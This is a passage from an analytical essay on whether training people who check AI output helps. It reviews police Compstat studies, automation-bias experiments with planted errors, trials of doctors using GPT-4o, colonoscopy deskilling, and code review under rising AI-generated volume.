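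An organisation that trains AI overseers could run into the same problem. If a hospital's radiologists learn to recognise and report the software's mistakes, the number of mistakes in the log will go up even though patients are safer. Researchers can avoid this problem by deliberately planting errors, because they then know how many there are.

In the police study, departments that computerised also required more training. Going from computerising none of the nine tasks to all of them was associated with about 200 extra hours for each new recruit, or 100 to 140 in stricter comparisons, against an average of 669. Garicano and Heaton think recruits spent most of this extra time learning to use the equipment. These departments therefore had both the technology and people trained to operate it, but still cleared no more crimes. This is what we would expect if the strong claim were true, but Garicano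 and Heaton didn't estimate the effect of the extra training by itself, and learning to use a terminal in a patrol car doesn't necessarily teach a recruit anything about solving crimes.

### Police computers with Compstat

The New York Police Department introduced Compstat in 1994 under Commissioner William Bratton. Analysts mapped recent crimes, and senior officers questioned local commanders about the maps at early-morning meetings. The commanders had to show that they understood the pattern in their area and were responding to it. In return, they received more authority and resources. Without the meetings, the maps would have given commanders the same information but much less reason to act on it.

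Garicano and Heaton looked for departments that combined five practices: computers for analysing crime, skilled officers, a problem-solving approach, the use of feedback, and assigning officers by area. Only 11% of the 1,768 agencies in this part of the study used all five. The table shows how clearance rates between 1997 and 2003 differed with each practice and with the full combination, after adjusting for local population, income, poverty and ethnic make-up. An asterisk marks a difference unlikely to arise by chance.

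| Percentage-point difference in clearance rate | All crimes | Violent crimes | Property crimes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All five practices together, beyond their separate effects | +2.3* | +3.2* | +1.6 |
| Computers | +1.0 | +1.9 | +1.5 |
| Skilled officers | +0.7 | 0.0 | +1.4* |
| Problem-solving | −0.5 | −2.1* | −0.4 |
| Feedback | −0.3 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Assignment by area | +0.7 | +0.7 | +0.7 |

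The top row is the evidence for complementarity. Departments with all five practices had a clearance rate 2.3 points higher than the separate effects would predict, or about a tenth of the average rate. This estimate is imprecise, and the data are consistent with anything from about 0.7 to 3.9 points. These departments also recorded fewer crimes per resident.

The evidence for this result is much weaker than the evidence that computers alone achieved nothing. The survey began asking about most of the management practices only in 1997, and some departments gave inconsistent answers from one survey to the next, so Garicano and Heaton averaged the answers and compared departments with each other. They couldn't compare a department before and after it adopted Compstat, which is the method that had removed the apparent benefit of computers for property crime. Garicano and Heaton acknowledge that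 good management could therefore account for the gap, and they call their results on complementarity "only suggestive".

The study's definition of Compstat is also loose. A department qualified if it answered yes to at least one question under each of the five headings in at least half of the surveys. It could qualify by keeping computer records of stolen property, training recruits for more than six months, encouraging officers to use a problem-solving method, giving patrol officers the results of citizen surveys, and assigning officers to areas. None of the questions covered the meetings or the authority of local commanders. The study therefore can't show that holding managers to account, Compstat's most distinctive feature, made the computers useful.

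Researchers disagree about how much Compstat achieved, even in the cities that made it famous. Garicano and Heaton cite work by the economist Steven Levitt, and by Rosenfeld, Fornango and Baumer, that disputes the claim that it greatly reduced crime.

The top row also does not isolate the effect of training. It compares the joint effect of five practices to the sum of their separate effects, so the extra gain could come from any two or more of them. For example, mapping crimes might help when officers work in fixed areas, regardless of their training.

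The row for skilled officers gives slight evidence against the strong claim. A department counted as having skilled officers if, on average, it trained recruits for more than six months or required some college education, or both. Such departments had a clearance rate for property crimes 1.4 points higher, even without the full combination. This is one significant result among many estimates, it doesn't hold for violent crime, and the measure combines training with education. But it is no weaker than the corresponding result for the full combination, which doesn't quite reach significance for property crime.

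### Training and redesign in wider surveys

In the steel and police studies, the gains mostly appeared when organisations changed several things at once. Results from broader surveys are less consistent. Shaw summarises a 1996 study by the economists Sandra Black and Lisa Lynch, who used a national survey of US employers to relate training to sales. Workplaces where employees spent more time in formal training away from the job were more productive, both in manufacturing and in other sectors.

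If training caused the difference, it worked in ordinary workplaces, many of which had presumably not reorganised. That would be hard to reconcile with the strong claim, but not the weak one. However, profitable firms can also afford more training, so the causation may run the other way.

Redesign doesn't always pay for itself either. Shaw also describes a 1999 study in which Peter Cappelli and David Neumark used a 1997 Census Bureau survey of more than 1,800 managers to examine practices such as self-managed teams, training people for several jobs, and profit sharing. These practices raised labour costs per worker and benefited the workers, but Cappelli and Neumark found no clear evidence that the organisations benefited.

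The mixed results may partly come from how surveys measure these practices. A company that lets its teams stop the production line and one that only holds a monthly meeting can both answer "yes" to a question about self-managed teams. Ichniowski and Shaw could tell such companies apart because they visited the plants. But researchers who study one industry can't be sure their results apply elsewhere, and stopping for a few minutes loses money on a steel line in a way that it doesn't in most offices.

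Rosemary Batt studied call centres, where the work is closer to that of most AI overseers. She surveyed 223 employees in 68 work groups at a regional telephone company. In Shaw's summary, employees in self-managed teams sold more and thought their service was better. Working as a group also seemed to help them use the technology. But giving individuals more discretion may have reduced quality. Employees who felt less secure in their jobs sold more, but the quality of their service suffered.

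Sales and quality moved in opposite directions there, which is a good reason not to judge AI oversight by output. If a hospital gave its radiologists more freedom, or made them more anxious about their jobs, they might read more scans each day but make more errors in their reports. This would look like a success in a study that counted only scans.

### Losses before gains

Economists use the term "productivity J-curve" for a temporary drop in performance like the one Milgrom and Roberts warn about, because a graph of productivity dips before it rises above its starting point. People produce less while they write and learn new procedures.

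Suppose a radiology department reads 1,000 scans a week. For six months, its staff spend a tenth of their time rebuilding the workflow around a new AI system, and the department reads only 900 a week. Afterwards it reads 1,050. A researcher who measures output after three months will find a 10% loss, and one who measures it after a year will find a 5% gain. The department doesn't make up the 2,600 scans it lost until 18 months after the start.

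Mismeasurement can also explain part of the dip. A hospital's accounts show a new scanner as an asset, but they usually show the same sum spent on training and new procedures only as a cost, although the benefit may last just as long. Shaw points out that firms typically don't measure their spending on workers as an investment. During the change, the hospital therefore seems to use more labour to produce less. Later it seems unusually productive, because nobody counts the skills and procedures it built up earlier.

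Black and Lynch's results on equipment fit this pattern. Workplaces with equipment less than a year old were less productive, while equipment between one and four years old raised productivity. The evidence is about equipment, but a natural explanation would be that people took time to learn to use it.

Shaw suggests that a similar delay could apply to the whole American economy. US employers adopted many of the new management practices in the 1980s and early 1990s, and labour productivity growth rose later, from about 1.5% a year in the first half of the 1990s to 2.4% from 1996 to 2001. She thinks the practices contributed, partly by making computers more useful. This can't be tested with the national figures, because nobody recorded how the practices spread through each industry.

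The J-curve is a convenient excuse for any disappointing project, so its supporters should say beforehand how long the dip will last. To test whether it could explain why police computers seemed to do so little, Garicano and Heaton checked whether an agency's computer use in the previous survey, typically three years earlier, predicted how many crimes it cleared now. It didn't, and neither did its computer use one survey before that.

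## What training changes in people who check AI output

The steel mills and police departments changed many things at once, so it is hard to tell from them how a course affects the person who takes it. Psychologists and medical researchers have studied this more directly by giving people the same task and the same amount of time, and varying their practice or the advice they receive. Most of these experiments are small, and most use simulations or written cases instead of real patients.

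### What a course contains

A course for overseers can explain how the system fails, let people practise on its errors, and teach them when to rely on it. The radiologist might be shown a slide explaining that the software mistakes calcifications for blood. She might then practise on fifty old scans, including a few with bleeds that the software missed, and get a list at the end of the ones she missed too.

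Teaching a doctor when to rely on the software is harder, because no simple rule covers every case. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning, distinguishes calibrated from uncalibrated reliance. In calibrated reliance, the doctor forms her own view before she looks at the system's answer, treats that answer as one piece of evidence, and investigates any disagreement. In uncalibrated reliance, she anchors on the system's answer and defers to it when her own view differs. Sánchez presents these as the two ends of a scale, not as types of doctor that anyone has observed.

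Real courses mix these elements with lessons on operating the tool. The public registration of a trial in Pakistan, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025), specifies at least ten hours of training in using ChatGPT, evaluating its output, and prompt engineering (wording requests so that the model answers them better). *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot exercise in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on what AI can and cannot do and then worked with a chatbot.

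Learning prompt engineering makes someone a better operator and may improve the answers she gets, but it doesn't necessarily help her recognise a bad one. An employer who counts only the total hours of "AI training" can't tell how many were spent learning to catch errors.

### Practice on the machine's errors

The simplest form of training is to warn people that the system can fail. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) tested whether practice on actual failures adds anything to a warning.

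Twenty-four engineering students were paid to look after a simulated spacecraft life-support system, though one was later excluded for not following the instructions. From time to time a fault occurred, such as a leaking valve. An automated aid then raised the alarm, named the fault and recommended a series of actions, which the student carried out. The students could also check the system themselves by clicking to see tank levels, gas flows and a graph of the last four minutes. They had two other small tasks to do at the same time.

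The students first learned to find and manage faults by hand. In a second session on another day, they learned to use the aid, and the researchers told all of them that it might fail and that they should cross-check it. For half the students, the aid worked perfectly during this practice. For the other half, it missed two of the ten practice faults, and the researchers made sure the students noticed. All the students then worked for 100 minutes and faced 14 faults. The aid handled 11 of them correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the last.

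The test therefore measured two kinds of mistake. An *omission error* happens when the machine raises no alarm and the person also overlooks the problem, such as a bleed that the hospital's software failed to flag. A *commission error* happens when the person follows a wrong recommendation, such as reporting a calcification as blood because the software marked it.

| | Warning only | Warning and practice on missed faults |
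| --- | --- | --- |
| Checks per minute while the aid showed no fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault that the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault that the aid missed | 22% | 18% |
| Accepted the wrong diagnosis | About three-quarters | About three-quarters |

Practice made a large difference to omission errors the first time the aid failed. The groups were small, so the percentages amount to about eight students out of ten against two out of eleven. By the second failure, the students who had received only a warning had caught up. They seem to have learned about as much from one real failure as the others had learned from practice.

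Simulated practice on known errors lets radiologists learn from failures without harming patients. In a hospital, the first failure may be a patient's unreported bleed, and the radiologist may never hear about it unless someone tells them how the case turned out.

Practising on missed alarms did not reduce commission errors, in which students accepted a wrong diagnosis. It also did not make them check diagnoses more thoroughly, as students in both groups looked at about 60% of the readings they needed to verify one. Students who caught the wrong diagnosis had looked at 89% of the relevant readings on earlier faults, while those who accepted it had looked at 49%.

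About a fifth of the students who accepted the wrong diagnosis (only three or four people) had looked at every reading that proved it wrong. Telling them to check more carefully would not have helped, because they had already seen the evidence.

Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper, in which the aid gave false diagnoses during practice. Trainees then showed the opposite pattern. They checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly but were no more watchful when it reported nothing. People apparently learn to distrust only the function that failed.

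Bahner and colleagues see this as a good sign, because trust should match the reliability of each function. It also means a course has to cover every important kind of failure. A radiology department would need some practice cases with missed bleeds and others with false alarms. If a vendor's update then failed in a new way, the course might not have prepared radiologists for it.

This experiment is some evidence against the strong claim that training helps only when the organisation changes too. Practice prevented errors even though nobody changed the workflow, roles or incentives. But the laboratory already had much of what a redesign would have to provide in a hospital. All the readings were available, the students could act on them without asking permission, and effective repairs existed. Bahner and colleagues also tested people on the same day as the training, so the experiment can't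 show whether the effect would last for months.

### Experience helps, but not enough

Manzey reached a less encouraging conclusion in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review he wrote with Raja Parasuraman. They write that automation bias affects beginners and experts, individuals and teams, and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". They add that simple practice does not overcome complacency, which here means monitoring the machine too little.

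This need not contradict the spacecraft experiment, because training can reduce a problem a great deal without preventing it entirely. Two of the eleven or so students who had practised in that experiment still overlooked the first missed fault. An organisation deciding whether to pay for a course needs to know how large the reduction is.

Parasuraman and Manzey also say that complacency, or monitoring a machine too little, occurs when people have several things to do and the manual tasks compete for their attention. A training course doesn't change how many tasks a person has.

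Radiologists are a useful test of expertise because they train for years to read images. Sánchez reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), who asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but twelve of the other forty were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

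Experience therefore reduced the loss of accuracy by more than a third, from 60 points to 37. A short course can't provide that experience, though, and the very experienced radiologists were still wrong more often than right. These figures probably overstate the problem in a real clinic because, as Sánchez notes, the AI was fictitious, its error rate was far above that of systems in clinical use, and no patient's treatment depended on the readings.

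Sánchez also describes Taib and colleagues' (2026) eye-tracking study of omission errors. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the readers found a median of 71% when working alone and 39% when using AI. This study is also small, and the researchers deliberately filled the test with errors.

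Part of the difficulty may not be specific to AI. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, researchers gave doctors the same wrong advice and attributed it either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice reduced the doctors' accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. If people are bad at judging advice in general, a course on how language models work may address only a small part of the problem.

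### What trained doctors gained from GPT-4o

More recent trials use large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An LLM can produce a whole diagnosis with reasons, unlike software that marks a spot on a scan. Qazi and colleagues, from the Lahore University of Management Sciences and several Lahore hospitals, ran two trials with doctors who had all taken a course on using LLMs.

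*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports the first. After the course, the researchers randomly assigned 60 doctors to use either the usual reference sources alone or those sources plus GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. Each doctor had 75 minutes for up to six written cases, and 58 finished.

Doctors with GPT-4o scored 71.4% on average, compared with 42.6% for doctors without it. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 27.5 points, with a margin of error of about 5 points. Both groups spent a little over ten minutes on each case.

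Doctors were scored on more than the right answer. According to Akhtar, they had to list three possible diagnoses, give the findings for and against each, choose the most likely one and propose up to three next steps. The final choice earned at most two points. Chatbots are good at producing complete lists, so part of the gain may come from fuller answers rather than better judgement about what is wrong with the patient.

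Both groups took the course, so the trial measures how much GPT-4o helps trained doctors. To measure how much the training helps, the researchers would also have needed untrained doctors, with and without the model. The preprint presents the result as a reason to teach doctors about AI, but the trial doesn't test that.

Comparing the Lahore result with untrained doctors means using a different trial, so the comparison needs caution. In a trial by Goh and colleagues (2024), which Sánchez reviews, 50 doctors worked through complex cases with or without GPT-4, and the researchers did not test any training. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it. After adjustment, the data were consistent with anything from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 8. Together, the two trials seem to show that training and the model complement each other, with the model adding 2 points for an ordinary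 doctor and 27.5 for a trained one.

The comparison is weak. Goh's doctors scored 74% without AI and the Lahore doctors scored 43%, so the Lahore doctors had far more room to improve. The two trials also used different models and recruited different doctors. Training may explain some of the difference between the gains of 2 and 27.5 percentage points, but neither trial shows how much.

In both trials, the model alone did better than the doctors who used it. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% in Goh's trial, and GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 points higher than the Lahore doctors who used it. So the course was not enough to make doctor and model together do better than the model alone.

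### What happened when the advice was wrong

Qazi and colleagues' second trial examined the opposite danger, that doctors would accept too much of the AI's output. It appeared as a preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, and in *NEJM AI* in 2026. The 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training, which covered what LLMs can do, prompt engineering and how to evaluate LLM output critically.

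All participants worked on six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. Half saw the original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. Three doctors graded the answers without knowing which group each participant was in.

Doctors given sound advice scored 84.9%, and those given partly wrong advice scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 points. Their first choice of diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with partly wrong advice.

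The average over six cases understates the loss on the affected ones. If the errors did no harm in the three cases with sound advice, the average loss on the other three was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors, reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the wrong advice affected only those who consulted it, their average loss on the three cases with wrong advice was about 40 points.

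The doctors in the trial lost 14 points despite 20 hours of training, so the training did not fully protect them. As Sánchez also points out, this does not show that the training failed. Every doctor in the trial had taken the course, so we can't tell how many points untrained doctors would have lost. If they would have lost 25, the course prevented almost half the harm. If they would have lost 14, it prevented none, and if they would have lost only 10, it made matters worse. A later trial of on-screen accuracy cues has the same limitation, since all of its doctors also had AI training.

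A second gap affects what the 14 points mean. The preprint attributes the loss to automation bias, but it compares doctors given bad advice with doctors given good advice, rather than with doctors given none. A doctor who spots all three errors and ignores the bad advice still has to solve those cases unaided, while doctors in the other group get useful help with theirs. She will probably score lower than they do, even though she did not believe the bad advice.

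The first trial gives a rough idea of how large this effect could be. Access to GPT-4o raised scores there by 27.5 points, so losing that help in half the cases would lower a doctor's average by about 14 points, which is the loss Qazi and colleagues found. The match may be a coincidence, because the two trials involved different doctors and the second supplied prepared recommendations. Some doctors very likely did follow the wrong advice, but the published averages don't show how much of the loss came from being misled and how much from going without help. Adding a third group with no AI advice would have made it possible to separate the two.

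A more informative trial would randomly assign doctors to take the course or not, then give each of them correct advice, wrong advice or no advice on different cases. It would show whether training reduces the harm from wrong advice and whether it makes doctors reject correct advice.

Doctors can easily cancel the benefit of a course by rejecting good advice. In the earlier example, the software is right on 98 scans in 100. Suppose a radiologist normally catches one of the two errors, and a course teaches her to catch both. If it also makes her wrongly overrule one of the 98 correct readings, the number of wrong final readings is unchanged. This risk grows with the system's accuracy, because a more accurate system leaves fewer errors to catch and more correct outputs to wrongly overrule.

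In the first Lahore trial, the doctors scored 11.5 points lower than the model alone, so they would have gained by trusting it more. In the second, at least some of them would have gained by trusting it less. A course that simply made doctors more suspicious would help in the second situation and hurt in the first. Doctors need to tell good advice from bad in the individual case. Sánchez hypothesises that this is difficult for diagnosis because checking a fluent diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one, whereas an endoscopist can check a flagged spot by looking at it. Nobody has tested this hypothesis directly.

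These results are also hard to blame on the doctors' working conditions. In the first trial, they used about ten of the twelve and a half minutes available per case. In both trials, they were free to ignore the model and had nobody to overrule. They were still vulnerable despite having time, authority and 20 hours of training, and many real clinics offer less of all three.

### Colonoscopy and the loss of unaided skill

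People may lose some of the skills they gained in training when they work with AI. The best-known direct measurement of this loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

AI software that marks suspicious spots on the live image raises this rate while it is on. Sánchez cites two randomised trials. In one, with 685 patients, the rate was 40.4% without the software and 54.8% with it. In the other, with 1,058 patients, it was 20.3% without and 29.1% with.

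Budzyń and colleagues (2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) studied how doctors who have become used to such software perform without it. Their study covered 19 experienced endoscopists at four centres in Poland. They used existing records to compare examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced the software with those done without AI in the three months after.

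| | Before the software arrived | After the software arrived |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Examinations without AI | 795 | 648 |
| Examinations in which the doctor found an adenoma | 226 | 145 |
| Detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% |

Doctors found adenomas in six fewer patients per 100 examinations, a drop of about a fifth. The drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for other factors.

Sánchez regards the finding as an early signal and gives several reasons for caution. The study compared examinations from before and after the software was introduced without randomising them, so something else that changed between the two periods, such as the season or a longer trend, could explain the result. Patients examined without the software once it was in routine use may also have been less likely to have adenomas than earlier patients. The study covers one country and six months, so it can't show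 whether the loss lasts or would occur in other specialties.

The statistical uncertainty may also be larger than reported. The published range, a drop of 1.6 to 10.5 points, is almost exactly what you get by treating all 1,443 examinations as independent, although they came from only 19 doctors. If a few doctors got much worse and the rest did not change, the finding depends heavily on which doctors took part.

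Even if the drop is real and the software caused it, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They may still recognise an adenoma but search less carefully because they have grown used to the software searching with them. Sánchez notes that the study can't distinguish between changes in ability, in behaviour and in how the department works. The remedy depends on the cause, because practice restores a faded skill, but a doctor who has stopped looking carefully might need only a reminder that the software is off.

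The finding is no reason to give up the software. Suppose adenoma detection rises by 9 to 14 points when the software is on, as in the two randomised trials, and falls by 6 points when it is off. A department would then find more adenomas overall if it used the software in more than roughly 30 to 40% of examinations. This estimate is rough because it combines results from different countries and doctors. It also assumes that doctors whose own skill has declined benefit as much from the software as the doctors in the trials did, and no study that Sánchez reviews followed assisted doctors for long enough to check.

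### Why doctors can't protect their own practice

The obvious remedy for fading skill is regular work without the machine, as Bainbridge proposed for process plants. Sánchez suggests something similar for doctors but notes that its effect on diagnosis is untested. An endoscopist can't easily arrange this practice for herself, because it has drawbacks for her patients, her colleagues and her own record.

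Based on the two trials, a department that left the software off for one examination in five would find adenomas in about two or three fewer patients per 100 examinations overall. Most of the missed adenomas would probably be small, since the larger gain from the software came mainly from those under a centimetre. Neither trial measured how many patients went on to develop cancer, so the harm to patients' health is unknown. Somebody still has to decide whether the loss is acceptable and what to tell patients.

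Regularly switching off the software to stay in practice would also lower the doctor's own detection rate. That rate is the main measure of her quality, so she would look worse than a colleague who never switches it off, unless the department recorded these examinations separately.

She also can't tell whether she needs the practice. The doctors in the Polish study averaged about 42 examinations without AI before the change and 34 after it. Over 34 examinations, a drop from 28% to 22% means finding adenomas in about eight patients instead of nine or ten, a difference that chance alone easily produces. An audit would need around 800 unaided examinations in each period to detect such a drop reliably. No single doctor could collect that many in a few months, so the department or a group of hospitals would have to pool them.

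For this reason, Sánchez proposes regular audits of unaided performance, but acknowledges that nobody knows how often to run them or how small a change they should detect. Pooling also has a drawback, because an average over twenty doctors can hide two who have declined badly.

Departments could avoid some of the risk to patients by testing doctors on recordings. A doctor could watch old examinations with known adenomas and mark the ones she sees without help from the software. This would show whether she still recognises an adenoma, but not whether she still handles the camera well enough to bring it into view. She would also know that she was being tested, and would probably search harder than usual. The test would still take an hour or two that is now used for appointments.

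A doctor who keeps up the skill may still be unable to use it when the software fails. Bainbridge argues that an operator who takes over from a machine should also be less busy than average. Correcting a misjudged action adds to his work. If an endoscopist's software stops halfway through a full day of appointments, she has the same number of patients but less help with each. Only the people who plan her day can give her time to slow down.

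## Workflow: how many cases reach the reviewer, when, and with what information

Whoever plans a reviewer's day first decides how many cases she gets. Suppose a radiologist needs eight minutes to check one of the software's readings properly. Fifty cases then take 400 minutes, a full working day. If the hospital sends her 500 cases in that time, she has 48 seconds for each.

Training can't change this calculation, but the calculation affects how useful training is. Suppose a radiologist's software is wrong on 2 readings in 100, and she notices half of its errors before training and 80% after. She can check only 50 cases properly a day, so the benefit of her training depends on which 50 she checks.

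| Cases she receives | Cases she checks | Errors among all her cases | Errors among those she checks | Errors caught without training | Errors caught with training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | All of them | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 500 | 50 at random | 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 500 | The 50 that the software rates as most doubtful | 10 | 6 | 3.0 | 4.8 |

If the volume rises tenfold and nothing else changes, the course still helps the reviewer catch 0.3 more errors a day, but more than nine a day get past her, up from 0.2. If the software also sorts the cases, and the doubtful pile contains six of the ten errors, the same course helps her catch 1.8 more errors a day. Sorting and training complement each other here because training helps more when the cases she reviews contain more errors. This calculation assumes that errors in doubtful cases are no harder to catch than others.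 Even with sorting, four errors a day remain in the 450 cases that nobody checks.

Hospitals are more likely to ask a radiologist to look at all 500 scans than to tell her to ignore 450 of them. The result then depends on how much she can see in the 48 seconds she has for each. Training might be nearly useless at that speed, or it might matter more because a trained reader knows where to look first.

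### Code review at a company that doubled its output

Software companies have already had a sudden rise in the number of code changes to review. A developer proposes a change by submitting a *pull request*, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged into the shared code. AI tools now write many of these changes, so the colleague oversees AI output.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The company did not limit spending on commercial AI coding tools. By April 2026, the average active developer submitted 44 pull requests a month, up from 21 in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-authored.

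Total volume grew to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers grew to 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests | Before the rise in volume | By the end of the study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |
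| Automated review by an AI tool | About 19% | About 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. It looks as though reviewers could read only a fixed amount carefully and approved the rest. A reviewer may also read good code closely and have nothing to say, but there is no obvious reason why this should have become more common as the volume rose.

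Percentages understate the change because the number of pull requests also grew. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 in April 2026. The number that received no human review rose from about 11 to about 99, a ninefold increase.

The evidence points to volume, rather than developers trusting AI code too much, as the cause of the decline in human review. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-authored were about as likely as the others to get a human review, and received about 9% more comments. The company also caused part of the decline deliberately, when it began to send some changes through AI review and automatic approval. Careful review was still slower in 2026 than before the surge. Before the surge, 90% of the merged changes that received a commented review were finished within about 63 hours. That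 figure peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. Average delays across the company improved mainly because fewer changes went through careful review.

### What merge and revert rates can show

None of this produced an obvious fall in quality. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell slightly, from 91% to 85%, and the share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell a little.

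The merge rate shows that the extra work reached the product instead of piling up, but it is almost no evidence of how good the review was, since it would be close to 100% if reviewers approved everything unread. The revert rate is more informative, because somebody has to find a problem after the merge before undoing the change. A wave of badly broken code would probably have raised the revert rate, so the study is decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality.

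It is much weaker evidence that review was as good as before. Reverts catch only faults that somebody notices quickly and considers serious enough to undo. They miss undiscovered security holes and code that works now but will be hard to change later. Developers can also repair a fault with a new change instead of reverting the old one. He and colleagues estimate that, at the level of AI use reached in April 2026, a developer's bug-fix pull requests grew 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. They had no access to the company's issue tracker, so they couldn't tell whether the fixes dealt with old faults or new ones.

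The researchers checked whether authors had to repair their AI-labelled changes. Within seven days of merging one, the author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository (a project's store of code) than after other merges. But the author was also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there, which suggests that the author was busier, not that the change was worse. The remaining gap of 0.3 points is indistinguishable from zero. The check is sensible, though a later fix in the same repository may be unrelated to the earlier change.

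Planting bugs for reviewers to find would be a better test than tracking the revert rate. Reviewers with twice the load might catch 60% of planted bugs instead of 80%, yet the revert rate could stay flat for months.

As far as the data show, everyone at this company had the same training, so the study can't show whether better-trained reviewers would have coped with the doubled load. The company was also an unusually favourable site for AI, according to He and colleagues, so its surge in volume was probably larger than most companies have seen.

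Wider samples suggest a smaller decline elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations with public AI projects. Colleagues reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no trace of AI, the same as in early 2024, and the rate for AI pull requests was typically about 8 points lower. That gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor, so it may come from a few very active people. The paper also reports a rate below 30% for "fleet operators", apparently people who run many coding agents at once. But only about half of their pull requests had human review in early 2024, before they had such agents, so AI can't explain all of the difference.

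Projects also seem to choose which changes to merge without review. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), the typical project merged almost nothing unreviewed. Among projects that did merge changes without review, the share of AI-agent changes merged unreviewed was 69% for tests, 41% for refactoring (tidying code without changing what it does) and 25% for bug fixes. This is a rough form of the sorting in the table at the start of this section. Its success depends on the skipped changes being low-risk, and a wrong test can hide a fault elsewhere.

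### A traffic light beside the advice

An organisation can give reviewers more information about each case instead of sending them fewer cases. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 72 doctors to see ChatGPT-5.1's diagnostic advice with or without a warning system. Each doctor worked on six written cases and could choose whether to look at the advice. The researchers had put clinically significant errors into the advice for three of the cases.

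According to the copy of the trial's registration at ClinicalTrials.Veeva, every doctor had to have completed at least ten hours of training in using a language model, on much the same topics as in the first Lahore trial. The session again lasted about 75 minutes. A website showed each doctor the same prepared advice instead of letting them chat with a live model, so differences in prompting skill couldn't affect the result.

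When doctors in the treatment group opened the advice, they also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical test questions, as a reminder that it makes mistakes, and a traffic light for the case in hand. The light's colour depended on the average of three confidence scores for the advice, one each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, which are made by different companies. Red meant the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange meant it was above that but below 100%, and green meant all three scores were 100%.

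Doctors with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Graders who didn't know each doctor's group scored the whole chain of reasoning, as in the earlier trials. The gain is about half the 14 points that doctors lost to partly wrong advice in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, though the two trials used different models and set-ups.

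We can't tell from the trial which cue caused the improvement, because every doctor in the treatment group got both. I suspect it was the traffic light, because it gives the doctor new information about this patient, while a general accuracy figure repeats something a course should already have taught. A trial with one more group, given only the accuracy figure, could settle it. The overall score also doesn't show whether doctors improved by rejecting more of the bad advice after a red light or by following more of the good advice after a green one.

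The light may work less well outside the trial. The researchers wrote the errors into the advice themselves, and other models can probably detect such errors more easily than mistakes a model makes on its own. One of the three models that rated the advice had also supplied it. If ChatGPT misreads a rare disease and the other two models make the same mistake, the doctor sees a green light.

### Why this is not evidence of complementarity

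The trial shows that changing the screen helps doctors who already have training. In the terms used earlier, it estimates f(T,R) − f(T). The researchers would also need f(R) − f(neither), the effect of the same cues on untrained doctors, but every group in the trial was trained.

Untrained doctors might gain only 3 points from the cues because they don't know how to check advice after a red light. In that case, training and the cues would be complements. Or they might gain 15 points because they trust the advice more to begin with and the warning surprises them, in which case the two would be substitutes.

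Adding 72 untrained doctors to the trial would probably not have settled the question. The published interval implies a standard error of about 3.2 points for the effect of the cues. The difference between two such effects has a standard error of about 4.5 points. The enlarged trial would therefore have had an 80% chance of detecting an interaction only if it were about 13 points or more, which is larger than the effect of the cues themselves.

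### From a prediction to a patient's bedside

A hospital can also put a person between the software and the staff who have to act on it. Kaiser Permanente, a health care organisation that owns 21 hospitals in Northern California, did this with a program called Advance Alert Monitor. Escobar, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration*, describe how it works for adults on ordinary wards:

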